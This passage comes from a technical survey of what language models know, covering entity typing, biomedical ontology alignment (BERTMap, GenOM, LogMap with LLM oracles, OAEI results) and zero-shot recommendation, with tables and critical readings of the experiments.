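| With BERT's guesses as well | 53.5 | 42.8 | 47.5 |
| With self-training as well | 53.6 | 45.3 | 49.1 |

The best earlier system had scored 44.8%. BERT's guesses added 2.9 points, and the researchers generated them with the same version of BERT that they then trained. Most of this gain therefore probably reflects knowledge that BERT already had but that ordinary fine-tuning had left unused. The 3.7 million extra sentences with pronouns that Dai and colleagues labelled this way may also have contributed.

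A model can score well on this dataset without storing many facts about particular entities. Pronouns make up roughly 40% of the mentions and names only 22%. BERT can't have stored anything about an unidentified "he", yet the final system scored 53.4% on pronouns, only slightly below its 56.3% on names. In one example, a man captured in 1795 "was confined at Dunkirk", which is enough to infer "prisoner". Pronouns may be easier in one respect, since "he" and "she" already reveal the general type.

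### Large models with a few examples in the prompt

Deshmukh and colleagues tested two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, on the same dataset without training them for typing. They gave the models 15 worked examples in the prompt and asked for all relevant types. The models had F-scores of 43.4% and 45.7%, compared with 50.7% for LITE, a trained system that judges whether a sentence implies a statement about the entity's type.

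The large models were much better at general types than at specific ones. Llama scored 73.1% on general types, 57.0% on fine types and 33.0% on ultra-fine types, and Qwen's scores followed the same pattern. Both models found only about 30% of the ultra-fine types that people had assigned, so a typical answer might include "person" but miss "ex-president". Some of these omissions may be differences in wording, because people often have several good words to choose from among the more than 10,000 possible types.

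Deshmukh and colleagues also tested whether models do better on entities they have seen more often. They estimated each mention's frequency from Google search results and used these estimates to divide the mentions into four groups. The estimates correlated at above 0.95 with counts in four large pretraining corpora.

| System | Rarest group | Most frequent group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained for typing | 19.4 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
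| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 37.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 39.9 | 48.9 | 9.0 |
| LITE, trained for typing | 45.6 | 54.2 | 8.6 |

The results are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that pretrained models perform poorly on rare entities because they have stored less about them, though that conclusion may be right. The LSTM, an older kind of network that uses pretrained word vectors but no pretrained language model, had the largest drop of the four. The groups also contain different kinds of mention. "The film" is typical of the most frequent group, and "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force" is typical of the rarest. The long phrase would be harder to type even for a model that had stored a lot about the police chief.

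Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested in *Narrative-UFET* whether more context helps entity typing. Qwen3-32B wrote a ten-sentence story around each original sentence without seeing the correct types. Llama's F-score rose from 42.5% to 49.6% when Qwen was instructed to change the entity's type during the story. It rose only to 45.1% with stories that kept the type constant, and fell slightly to 41.7% with real surrounding text.

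Since the story writer saw only the sentence and the mention, anything it added came from its weights or was invented. The gain was almost entirely in recall, which rose from 40.6% to 55.1%. A story that presents someone in several roles gives the model more candidate types, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for the number of types mentioned. Their results for Qwen are harder to interpret. Its score rose from 29.6% to 42.2%, but Deshmukh and colleagues had measured 45.7% for the same model without a story.

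### Knowing the class without knowing the facts

Entity typing can reveal knowledge that factual questions miss. Almost any article about a singer indicates that the person is a singer, but few give a birthplace, so a model has many more chances to learn an entity's class than an individual fact about it. BERT may therefore have stored other information about people whose dates of birth it failed to predict in the LAMA tests.

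Huang and colleagues found evidence of such class knowledge when they generated extra training examples. They took a sentence about a duet with Marc Anthony and added the template "Marc Anthony, as well as ___, is a singer". The model filled the blank with Beyoncé, Jennifer Lopez and Rihanna, none of whom appear in the sentence. It also made errors, such as generating Honolulu as an island and cannibalism as a disaster, but the generated examples still improved typing accuracy on Few-NERD from 57.4% to 59.7%.

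When a term is given without a sentence, a model has no context to help type it. Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026), in *When Does Bigger Help?*, gave 13 models single terms from two medical ontologies and one materials science ontology. For each term, a search program supplied ten candidate classes, and the models chose among them without worked examples. GPT-5.5 had F-scores between 72% and 77%. These are good results without context, but the tests contained only 19, 53 and 29 terms, and a term's name may suggest its class.

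The small models in this experiment mostly failed to choose among the candidate classes. On the medical ontology with 53 terms, Qwen3.5-0.8B had a recall of 90.6% and a precision of 9.1%. Accepting all ten candidates for every term would give the same scores if the right class was among them for 48 of the terms, so the scores are no evidence that the model knew anything about the terms. GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem on the smallest test, where it found the right class for only one of 19 terms.

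Large models can assign types to entities in knowledge graphs without being trained for the task, but the published scores use a lenient measure. In *AutoSchemaKG*, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3 models write at least three type phrases for each entity, using some of its neighbours in the graph as context. The 70-billion-parameter version recovered 89.5% of the types on a Freebase dataset and 94.6% on one from YAGO, another large knowledge graph. The measure gives credit for similar meanings, so these scores can't be compared with the exact-match scores on mentions.

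*Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) uses types from DeepSeek-V3 to help complete FB15k-237. Types can help even when the model can't supply the missing fact. In the earlier query about Stan Laurel's type of union, for example, they would rule out HBO and the Crusades. DeepSeek-V3 based its types on sampled triples and its own knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 98.03% of a sample of 3,000 to be appropriate. But "person" is also an appropriate type for Alan Turing, so types can score well on this test and still be too general.

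## Ontology alignment with language models

Ontology alignment mostly requires facts about words, whereas entity typing often requires facts about particular people or things. For example, knowing that a heart attack is a myocardial infarction is enough to match those two classes. Medical texts state many such equivalences, so a language model has probably stored a good number of them.

An alignment system outputs a set of mappings. A mapping ⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩ consists of an entity from each ontology, the relation r between them and a confidence c between 0 and 1. For example, ⟨heart attack, myocardial infarction, ≡, 0.95⟩ marks the two classes as equivalent with high confidence. The relation can also be subsumption, in which one class is broader than the other. Most studies test only equivalence, though *AgentMap* (2026) covers both.

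### The shared tests

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared alignment systems on common tasks since 2004. The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*). Studies of language models mostly use the biomedical tasks, which are the anatomy task and the five tasks of the Bio-ML track.

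| Task | Subject | Classes in each ontology | Reference mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse–human | anatomy | 2,744 and 3,304 | 1,516 |
| OMIM–ORDO | diseases | 9,648 and 9,275 | 3,721 |
| NCIT–DOID | diseases | 15,762 and 8,465 | 4,686 |
| SNOMED–FMA | body parts | 34,418 and 88,955 | 7,256 |
| SNOMED–NCIT | drugs | 29,500 and 22,136 | 5,803 |
| SNOMED–NCIT | tumours | 22,971 and 20,247 | 3,804 |

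(The abbreviations stand for medical vocabularies. SNOMED, for instance, is a very large one for clinical records, and NCIT belongs to the US National Cancer Institute.)

The reference alignment for anatomy is hand-curated, while those for Bio-ML come from Mondo and UMLS, two resources that link medical vocabularies. All are public, and participants may check their systems against them during development. For some Bio-ML entries, OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) accepts finished alignments on trust, without running the system that produced them.

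Much of the matching requires no medical knowledge. On the anatomy task, a baseline that matches two classes only if their names are the same, ignoring details such as capitalisation, has a precision of 0.997, a recall of 0.622 and an F-score of 0.766. The organisers therefore also report recall on mappings between classes with different names. The best system of 2025, Matcha, found 82% of these.

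### BERTMap

BERTMap, published in 2022, adapts BERT to the two ontologies it has to match. It has four stages:

1. **Fine-tuning.** Ontologies often list several names for a class. BERTMap uses pairs of names for the same class as examples of synonyms, and pairs of names for different classes as examples of non-synonyms. It fine-tunes a medical version of BERT to tell them apart, so it doesn't need any known mappings.
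2. **Candidate search.** An index of word pieces finds classes in the other ontology whose names share unusual pieces with the name of the class in question. BERT scores only these candidates.
3. **Extension.** If two classes match, their parents and children may well match too. BERTMap scores these neighbouring pairs and adds the ones with high scores.
4. **Repair.** A program removes mappings that would make the combined ontologies contradict themselves, for example by placing a class under two others that cannot overlap.

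BERTMapLt, a lightweight version of BERTMap, leaves out BERT and compares names as strings, so the difference between the two shows what BERT adds. *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) lists F-scores for both versions and several other systems on the Bio-ML tasks.

| System | OMIM–ORDO | NCIT–DOID | SNOMED–FMA | Drugs | Tumours | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTMapLt | 0.623 | 0.839 | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.745 |
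| BERTMap | 0.646 | 0.883 | 0.790 | 0.730 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| LLMs4OM | 0.641 | 0.830 | 0.256 | 0.680 | 0.495 | 0.580 |
| LogMapBio | 0.715 | 0.908 | 0.680 | 0.737 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| GenOM | 0.726 | 0.901 | 0.771 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.785 |

BERT raised the F-score slightly on four tasks but lowered it by 0.109 on tumours, where precision fell from 0.831 to 0.557. On average, string comparison worked about as well as BERT.

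BERT did much better in a second test, in which each system received a class and a list of candidates that included the right one. BERTMap was good at putting the right candidate first, with an average mean reciprocal rank of 0.941, compared with 0.858 for BERTMapLt. BERT was less useful for deciding whether a class has any counterpart at all, which is also necessary for finding a complete alignment.

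### Systems that retrieve candidates and ask a large model

Without fine-tuning, large language models can judge whether two classes match, but there are too many pairs to check them all: SNOMED–FMA alone has about 3.1 billion. OLaLa (2023), LLMs4OM (2024) and MILA (2025) therefore first retrieve a few candidates for each class, usually by comparing embeddings of the class names, and then ask a large model about those. OLaLa uses a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and LLMs4OM uses GPT-3.5. MILA also tries to ask fewer questions. Agent-OM divides the work between a retriever, which collects information about each class, and a matcher, which compares the classes. Agent-OM came second to Matcha in the 2025 anatomy task, with an F-score of 0.920.

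LLMs4OM did far worse than string comparison on Bio-ML. On SNOMED–FMA its precision was only 0.211, so nearly four out of five of its mappings were wrong. The large number of false candidates makes low precision likely. With ten candidates for each SNOMED class, the model has to answer about 344,000 questions, and the right answer is "yes" for at most 7,256 of them. If it wrongly accepts just 2% of the rest, it adds about 6,700 false mappings, almost as many as the true ones.

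Simple rules can remove some of these errors. Rovai (2026), in *Open Ontologies*, found that allowing each class only one partner raised the F-score on anatomy from 0.728 to 0.832. With that rule in place, changing the weights of the similarity measures changed the score by less than 0.004.

A system tuned on the OAEI tasks may also fail elsewhere. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues, in which a prompting method developed for OAEI tasks lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment. They attributed the drop to the greater number of candidates and to mappings between broader and narrower classes.

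### Definitions written by the model

Labels are often short, and many classes have no description. GenOM, the system built by Song and colleagues, fills this gap by having a language model write a definition for every class:

1. A program collects the class's label, synonyms, parent classes and, where available, its logical definition.
2. Qwen2.5-7B writes a short definition from this information and whatever it has stored about the term.
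3. An embedding model turns the label, synonyms and definition into a vector, and an index returns the ten nearest classes in the other ontology.
4. Qwen2.5-32B receives the labels, synonyms, parents and definitions of both classes and answers YES or NO.
5. GenOM keeps pairs that pass a threshold of 0.9 for both the similarity of the vectors and the probability of YES. It then adds the matches found by BERTMapLt.

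The probability in the last step comes from the scores z that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

P(YES) = e^(z_YES) / (e^(z_YES) + e^(z_NO))

GenOM has the highest mean F-score in the table above, though Song and colleagues chose its thresholds on the tumour task, which may have inflated that score. The gain was largest on OMIM–ORDO, where GenOM found 64.3% of the reference mappings and BERTMapLt found 49.7%, both with a precision of 0.834. GenOM therefore found roughly 540 more correct mappings than BERTMapLt's string comparison.

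Song and colleagues measured the effect of the definitions by having Qwen2.5-32B rank candidates first with only the labels and then with the labels and definitions.

| Task | MRR, label only | MRR, with definition | Hits@1, label only | Hits@1, with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMIM–ORDO | 0.723 | 0.903 | 62.5% | 86.0% |
| NCIT–DOID | 0.919 | 0.949 | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| SNOMED–FMA | 0.866 | 0.871 | 81.9% | 81.9% |
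| SNOMED–NCIT, drugs | 0.806 | 0.918 | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| SNOMED–NCIT, tumours | 0.891 | 0.928 | 84.1% | 88.8% |

Definitions helped on four tasks and made almost no difference on SNOMED–FMA. Song and colleagues describe them as drawing on knowledge stored in the language model, but the model that wrote them was also given each class's synonyms and parents, which the label-only version lacked. Some of the gain may come from that information. Definitions written from the label alone would have been a cleaner test.

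The label-only scores are some evidence of stored knowledge, since the judge had no other information, but it could also have picked many of the right candidates because the labels looked alike.

Some model-written definitions add very little to the class label, such as "Infarction of the middle cerebral artery" for "Middle cerebral artery infarction". Song and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score definitions for correctness and for how well they distinguish a class from its closest neighbour, with a penalty for repeating the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, definitions by Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.764, only slightly higher than the 0.734 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model less than a quarter of its size.

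Definitions can also cause errors. The judge matched "Biperiden hydrochloride" with "Biperiden", a drug for Parkinson's disease, because their definitions described the same medical use. The ontologies list them as different substances, since the first is a salt of the second.

### LogMap with a language model as its oracle

In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) use the language model much more sparingly. Their system builds on LogMap, a matcher from 2011 that compares names and hierarchies and uses logic to avoid contradictions. LogMap accepts the clear matches and can either refer the uncertain ones to an oracle, an outside judge such as a medical expert, or settle them with its own rules. Lushnei and colleagues use a language model as the oracle.

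They tested GPT-4o Mini and four of Google's Gemini Flash models (1.5, 2.0, 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5) on nine tasks. Six are listed above, and the other three involve matching large parts of FMA, SNOMED and the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI) with one another. The experiments cost less than $50 in total.

Each model received six versions of the question, and every version named both classes and at least one parent class for each. Two versions were structured lists and four were ordinary sentences. Some added a second level of parents, synonyms or both. In one example, the mouse class is "alveolus epithelium" with the parent "lung epithelium", and the human class is "Alveolar_Epithelium" with the parent "Epithelium". The version with synonyms adds that the human class is also known as "Lung Alveolar Epithelia". The model had to answer True or False.

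An oracle can make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of true mappings that it accepts, and specificity is the share of false mappings that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect oracle scores 1. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Accepting everything also scores 0, since it gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

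LogMap classed 259 mappings in the mouse–human task as uncertain, of which 165 were true and 94 false. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when given ordinary sentences with synonyms, accepting 157 of the true mappings (sensitivity 0.951) and rejecting 70 of the false ones (specificity 0.744). Its Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.695. LogMap's own rules accepted all 259 mappings, which gives an index of 0.

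The table compares LogMap's own decisions with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and shows the F-score of the complete alignment in each case.

| Task | Uncertain mappings, true / false | Youden's index, LogMap | Youden's index, Gemini 2.5 | F-score, LogMap | F-score, with Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse–human | 165 / 94 | 0.000 | 0.695 | 0.880 | 0.898 |
| NCIT–DOID | 364 / 492 | 0.000 | 0.546 | 0.869 | 0.895 |
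| OMIM–ORDO | 172 / 227 | −0.106 | 0.818 | 0.592 | 0.626 |
| SNOMED–FMA, body parts | 369 / 619 | 0.029 | 0.553 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| SNOMED–NCIT, tumours | 704 / 601 | 0.051 | 0.433 | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| SNOMED–NCIT, drugs | 297 / 260 | −0.005 | 0.517 | 0.711 | 0.719 |
| FMA–NCI | 410 / 475 | 0.431 | 0.445 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| FMA–SNOMED | 831 / 621 | 0.166 | 0.333 | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| SNOMED–NCI | 1,450 / 1,128 | 0.281 | 0.609 | 0.743 | 0.751 |
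| Average | 529 / 502 | 0.094 | 0.550 | 0.737 | 0.749 |

### Why better judgements barely raised the F-score

Gemini was much better than LogMap at judging the uncertain mappings, but the average F-score rose by only 0.012 because LogMap produces most of an alignment without consulting the oracle. In the mouse–human task, LogMap alone outputs 1,402 mappings, about 1,285 of them correct. It accepts all the uncertain mappings, so a perfect oracle could improve the result only by removing the 94 false ones. That would leave 1,308 mappings and raise the F-score from 0.880 to about 0.91. Gemini raised it to 0.898, more than half of the possible gain.

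The oracle also can't add a true mapping that LogMap never considered. On OMIM–ORDO, LogMap's alignment misses more than half of the reference mappings, and most of the missing ones aren't among its uncertain mappings, so recall would stay low even with an almost ideal oracle. Across the nine tasks, Gemini raised precision from 0.811 to 0.851 but rejected some true mappings, which lowered recall slightly from 0.691 to 0.683.

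Youden's index also understates how well LogMap's rules perform. Accepting every uncertain mapping would score 0, even though about 51% of these mappings were true and no recall would be lost.

Lushnei and colleagues' figures show that using Gemini 2.5 as the oracle lowered the F-score very slightly on FMA–NCI and more on FMA–SNOMED, although they write that the oracle improved it on every task. On FMA–SNOMED, Gemini 2.5 rejected 52% of the true mappings it was asked about. Gemini 2.0 was a weaker judge overall but improved the F-score on all nine tasks, and its average was also 0.749. At least on anatomy, it was far more likely to accept mappings, which protected recall.

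Lushnei and colleagues also simulated human experts by taking the right answers from the reference alignment and randomly making a fixed share of them wrong. LogMap did significantly worse with Gemini 2.5 than with simulated experts who erred 10% of the time, and about as well as with those who erred 20% of the time. Gemini's sensitivity and specificity imply a similar error rate, roughly 24% of the 9,279 uncertain mappings. Real experts don't make mistakes at random, so we can't infer much from this comparison about how Gemini would compare with a doctor. Even simulated experts who erred 30% of the time improved on LogMap's own rules, which shows how weak those rules are on the uncertain mappings.

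Lushnei and colleagues suggest that combining several oracles might give more reliable answers. *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (2026) similarly combines whole alignment techniques by voting.

### The 2025 competition

LogMap with Gemini 2.5 entered the 2025 campaign as LogMapLLM. In the Bio-ML track, it came second of ten, with an average F-score of 0.751. LogMap alone scored 0.718 and came fifth, behind BERTMap and BERTMapLt. (These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because the track doesn't score systems against the complete reference alignments.)

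LogMapBio, which doesn't use a language model, came first. It searches BioPortal, an online collection of biomedical ontologies, for ontologies that can link the two being aligned. If a class in OMIM and a class in ORDO both match the same class in a third ontology, they probably match each other. Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) point out in *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* that this traditional method beat more sophisticated systems based on machine learning and large language models.

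On the OMIM–ORDO task, LogMapBio found 60.9% of the reference mappings and LogMapLLM found 47.6%. LogMapBio's bridging ontologies supplied equivalences that LogMap had missed, whereas Gemini, in LogMapLLM, could only accept or reject the mappings LogMap proposed. LogMapLLM's lower score therefore doesn't show that Gemini had stored fewer of these equivalences than BioPortal contains. GenOM, which uses language models to find candidates as well as to judge them, found 64.3% of the reference mappings on the same task.

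The OAEI (2026) campaign again included the anatomy and Bio-ML tracks, with results due at the end of September, so the 2025 ranking may already be out of date.

### Stored knowledge and supplied synonyms

A correct answer from the oracle can come from equivalences stored in the model's weights or from the synonyms and parent classes given in the question. Comparing versions of the question helps separate these two sources. Lushnei and colleagues give full figures for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 259 uncertain mappings from the mouse–human task.

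| Version of the question | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured list, one level of parents | 0.082 | 1.000 | 0.082 |
| Structured list, two levels | 0.055 | 0.991 | 0.045 |
| Sentences, one level | 0.483 | 0.943 | 0.426 |
| Sentences, two levels | 0.435 | 0.962 | 0.397 |
| Sentences, one level, synonyms | 0.825 | 0.764 | 0.590 |
| Sentences, two levels, synonyms | 0.688 | 0.793 | 0.481 |

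(Another table in the paper has the sensitivity and specificity for the fifth row the other way round. Youden's index is the same in both.)

With one level of parents, adding synonyms raised the number of true mappings that Qwen3-8B accepted from about 80 to 136 out of 165. If the model had stored all these synonyms and could use them, including them in the question should have made little difference. The synonyms also raised the number of false mappings it accepted from 5 to about 22, so part of their effect was to make it more likely to accept any mapping, true or false.

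But the model may have stored an equivalence even if it rejects the mapping. Rewriting the structured list as sentences added no information about the classes, yet it raised the number of accepted true mappings from about 14 to 80. Song and colleagues found something similar with GenOM. In many cases, the model almost never answered YES when they simply asked whether two concepts were equivalent.

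Adding a second level of parents slightly lowered Youden's index in all three comparisons. Parent classes may be less useful than synonyms because two ontologies can arrange the same class differently, as with "lung epithelium" and "Epithelium" in the earlier example.

None of the six versions gave the names alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how Qwen3-8B would do without help from the ontologies. A model also may not need medical knowledge to answer correctly from the names, since "alveolus epithelium" and "Alveolar_Epithelium" are nearly the same words. It seems less likely that the models had memorised the reference alignment, because their Youden's index was about 0.01 when the questions contained only the classes' identifiers.

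Larger models weren't always better oracles. With sentences and synonyms, Qwen3-8B scored 0.590 on this task, while the older Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.348. Llama accepted 98.9% of the true mappings but rejected only 35.9% of the false ones. It may well have recognised related terms, but it was poor at detecting when their meanings differed.

### Fine-tuning on invented ontologies

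Large models are hard to fine-tune for ontology alignment because reference alignments are scarce. Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2026), in *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data*, used Microsoft's Phi-4 to generate training examples. They reasoned that writing two ontologies to fit a given alignment is easier than finding the alignment between two given ontologies. A program first generated an alignment with blanks for the names. Phi-4 then filled in the blanks and wrote a pair of small ontologies to fit it. This produced 4,650 pairs with mappings and 2,000 without any. The pairs without mappings were meant to teach the fine-tuned model when not to match.

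They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on these examples and tested it on five OAEI datasets outside medicine. The table gives F-scores for simple mappings, which link one entity to one other entity.

| Model | Conference | Enslaved | GeoLink | Hydrography | Taxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on the other four datasets | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
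| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on invented data | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning on invented ontologies improved the score on every dataset, probably mainly by teaching the model the task and the output format, a formal alignment language that many models have rarely seen. The examples weren't designed to convey facts about the test ontologies, and a score of zero generally means that a system produced no alignment. Fine-tuning seems to work in much the same way in closed-book question answering.

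The larger Qwen3-14B did better on four of the five datasets without fine-tuning. The test was also easier than a real alignment, because Sousa and colleagues selected the relevant parts of each ontology by hand.

Complex mappings connect a class with a combination of others. For example, "accepted paper" in one ontology may correspond to "paper" with the decision "acceptance" in another. The fine-tuned model had an F-score of 0.00 for these mappings on all five datasets because it had learned to produce only one-to-one mappings. Qwen3-14B scored between 0.07 and 0.28.

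### The kinds of mistake that models make

An F-score counts every wrong mapping equally, whether it matches a chairman to a piece of furniture or to the chair of a particular session. In *OAEI-LLM*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed a finer classification of these errors, using examples from ontologies about academic conferences. They extended it in *OAEI-LLM-T* (2025), which records the mistakes of ten language models on seven OAEI tracks.

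| Type of mistake | Example, where the reference maps "Chairman" to "Chair" |
|---|---|
| Missing from the model's alignment | The model finds no match for "Chair" |
| Missing from the reference | The model maps "Chairman" to "Chair", but the reference has no mapping for either |
| Too broad | "ConferenceRole" and "Chair" |
| Too narrow | "SessionChair" and "Chair" |
| False | "ConferenceFurniture" and "Chair" |
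| Disputed | "ConferenceChair" and "Chair" |

Qiang and colleagues call any disagreement with the reference alignment a hallucination. The term is misleading because the reference can be wrong, as they acknowledge. They ran the models inside Agent-OM, so a missing mapping may also be caused by its retriever.

Most of the models' incorrect mappings on the anatomy task were disputed or too narrow, and very few were plainly false. The GPT, Claude and Qwen models tended to miss mappings, while the Gemma and ChatGLM models tended to add mappings that the reference lacks. These results depend on GPT-4o, which sorted the incorrect mappings and was also one of the ten models tested. It was instructed to count a mapping as false only if the two terms were irrelevant to each other, so that category was almost bound to be small.

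Even so, the pattern fits the errors of GenOM and of Llama 3 as an oracle. The models usually identify what a medical term is about, but they are less reliable on fine distinctions, such as between a drug and its salt. Ontologies also sometimes differ on these distinctions. GenOM's judge rejected a match between "Quetiapine-containing product" and "QUETIAPINE" because one is a medicine and the other its active ingredient. This counted as a mistake because the reference alignment treats them as equivalent, although a pharmacist would probably have rejected the match too.

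## Recommendation from a language model's knowledge of items

A recommender system suggests films, books or products that a user may like. Conventional systems learn from interaction data, such as records of what people watched, bought or rated. Many use collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar histories liked. Like the embedding models for knowledge graphs, collaborative filtering needs no information about the items themselves.

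A language model lacks these records unless someone supplies them, but its pretraining text describes many films and books. Two kinds of knowledge stored from that text could help it recommend items. Item knowledge, which researchers usually call content-based knowledge, covers what an item is, such as its genre, author or plot. Co-preference knowledge, usually called collaborative knowledge, covers which items the same people tend to like. A model could recommend *The Imitation Game* to someone who liked *A Beautiful Mind* because both are about mathematicians, or because many people online praise both. People often like items that are similar to each other, so the two kinds of knowledge overlap and are hard to separate in experiments.

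### BERT on books, films and music

Penha and Hauff (2020) provided the first direct evidence on both kinds in *What does BERT know about books, movies and music?* by testing BERT without fine-tuning. To test item knowledge, they had BERT fill the blank in sentences such as "Pulp Fiction is a movie of the ___ genre". As a control, they left out the title, as in "It is a movie of the ___ genre". The table shows the share of correct genres that BERT found.

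| | Books | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction, no title | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| First prediction, with title | 10.9% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Top five, no title | 25.9% | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| Top five, with title | 29.6% | 50.5% | 41.2% |

Giving BERT an item's title more than doubled the score of its first genre prediction for films and music, so BERT had stored something about individual items. But most of its top-five score came from knowing which genres are common, and for music the title did not improve that score.

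A second test used another of BERT's pretraining tasks, judging whether one sentence follows another. For item knowledge, BERT had to match a review with the right title. For co-preference knowledge, it had to continue "If you liked *The Hobbit*" with an item the same user had rated, such as *Lord of the Rings*, rather than one the user hadn't, such as *Twilight*. With five candidates, where guessing would score 20%, BERT matched 63.6% of book reviews, 42.0% of film reviews and 53.7% of music reviews. On co-preferences, it scored 40.2% for books, 36.7% for films and 33.3% for music.

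Penha and Hauff concluded that BERT had stored more item knowledge than co-preference knowledge. The scores fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because a whole review gives far more clues than a single liked item. BERT could also answer some co-preference questions from item knowledge, for example by knowing that *The Hobbit* and *Lord of the Rings* have the same author.

They then fine-tuned BERT to pick the right reply in conversations about films. They scored it by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when correct items are nearer the top. A single correct item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so rank 1 scores 1 and rank 3 scores 0.5. In nDCG@10, items below rank 10 score 0. BERT learned what a suitable reply looks like, but not which film to recommend. It scored 0.81 when the wrong candidates were replies from other conversations. When they were copies of the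 right reply with a random film swapped in, it scored 0.06, while ordering the 50 candidates at random would score about 0.09.

### From a viewing history to a ranked list

GPT-3.5 could rank items without any fine-tuning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, turned a user's history into a prompt as follows:

1. A program lists the titles that the user has watched or bought, in order.
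2. It adds 20 candidate titles, one of which is the item the user actually chose next. The other 19 are random.
3. It asks the model to rank the candidates by how likely the user is to want them.
4. It searches the model's answer for the candidate titles. GPT-3.5 named something outside the list in about 3% of cases, which can simply count as errors.

The prompt contains only titles, so any other information about the items must come from the model's weights. The table gives nDCG@10 in per cent for MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, and for video games reviewed on Amazon. The figure for random order is a calculation.

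| System | Learned from the dataset's interactions | MovieLens | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | no | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Similarity of titles (BM25) | no | 17.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | no | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | no | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| Most popular first | yes | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| BPRMF, collaborative filtering | yes | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| SASRec, a network that learns from item order | yes | 78.9 | 75.9 |

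GPT-3.5 did much better than chance, and its results on films can't have come from matching words shared between titles, because that method scored below chance. But it was far behind the trained systems, and on MovieLens even a list sorted by popularity beat it. Such a list has an advantage when candidates are chosen at random, because most of them are obscure.

Hou and colleagues altered the user's history to find out how GPT-3.5 used it. Replacing the items with random ones lowered the score, so the recommendations did depend on the user. Shuffling the real items made almost no difference, so GPT-3.5 did not use their order. Adding a sentence that pointed out the most recent item helped a little. Histories of 50 items gave worse results than histories of five. The model also ranked the right item lower when it appeared near the end of the candidate list, an effect unrelated to either kind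 of knowledge.

A harder test used the top three suggestions of seven other systems as candidates, with no guarantee that the right item was among them. On films, GPT-3.5 scored 6.9, ahead of BPRMF (4.4) and popularity (4.1) but behind SASRec (10.5). On games, it scored 2.8, slightly below BPRMF's 3.0.

### Requests made in conversation

When people ask for a film, they usually describe what they want, which a viewing history doesn't record. He, Steck and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller models conversations in which people asked for films, and asked each model for 20 titles. A program matched the titles to the dataset's films, allowing for small differences in spelling. About 95% of the titles from the two GPT models were in the film database IMDb, so these two models rarely invented films.

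The standard test counted every film in the reply as a recommendation, including films the two people had already discussed, so a program that copied earlier titles beat most trained systems. After the researchers removed repeated films, the GPT models beat all the trained systems on all three datasets.

They then altered the conversations in three ways. Keeping only the film titles lowered Recall@5, the share of the recommended films that appeared among a model's first five, by more than 60% on average. Removing only the titles lowered it by less than 10% for the GPT models, as did replacing the titles with random ones. The table compares GPT-4 with the best trained system, which learned from conversations altered in the same way. INSPIRED and ReDIAL contain conversations between paid workers, while the third dataset contains real requests from Reddit.

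| Input | System | INSPIRED | ReDIAL | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text without titles | GPT-4 | 12.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Text without titles | best trained system | 9.0% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Titles without text | GPT-4 | 5.2% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Titles without text | best trained system | 8.7% | 8.8% | 1.8% |

He and colleagues concluded that language models mainly use item knowledge and are weak on co-preferences. Their alterations show only which part of the input mattered. A model that sees only titles can still use item knowledge, for example by suggesting another film by the same director, and a list of titles contains less information about what the user wants than the full request. The comparison with trained systems is stronger evidence. On INSPIRED and ReDIAL, those systems made better recommendations than GPT-4 from the same titles, so they had learned co-preferences that GPT-4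 had not stored or could not use.

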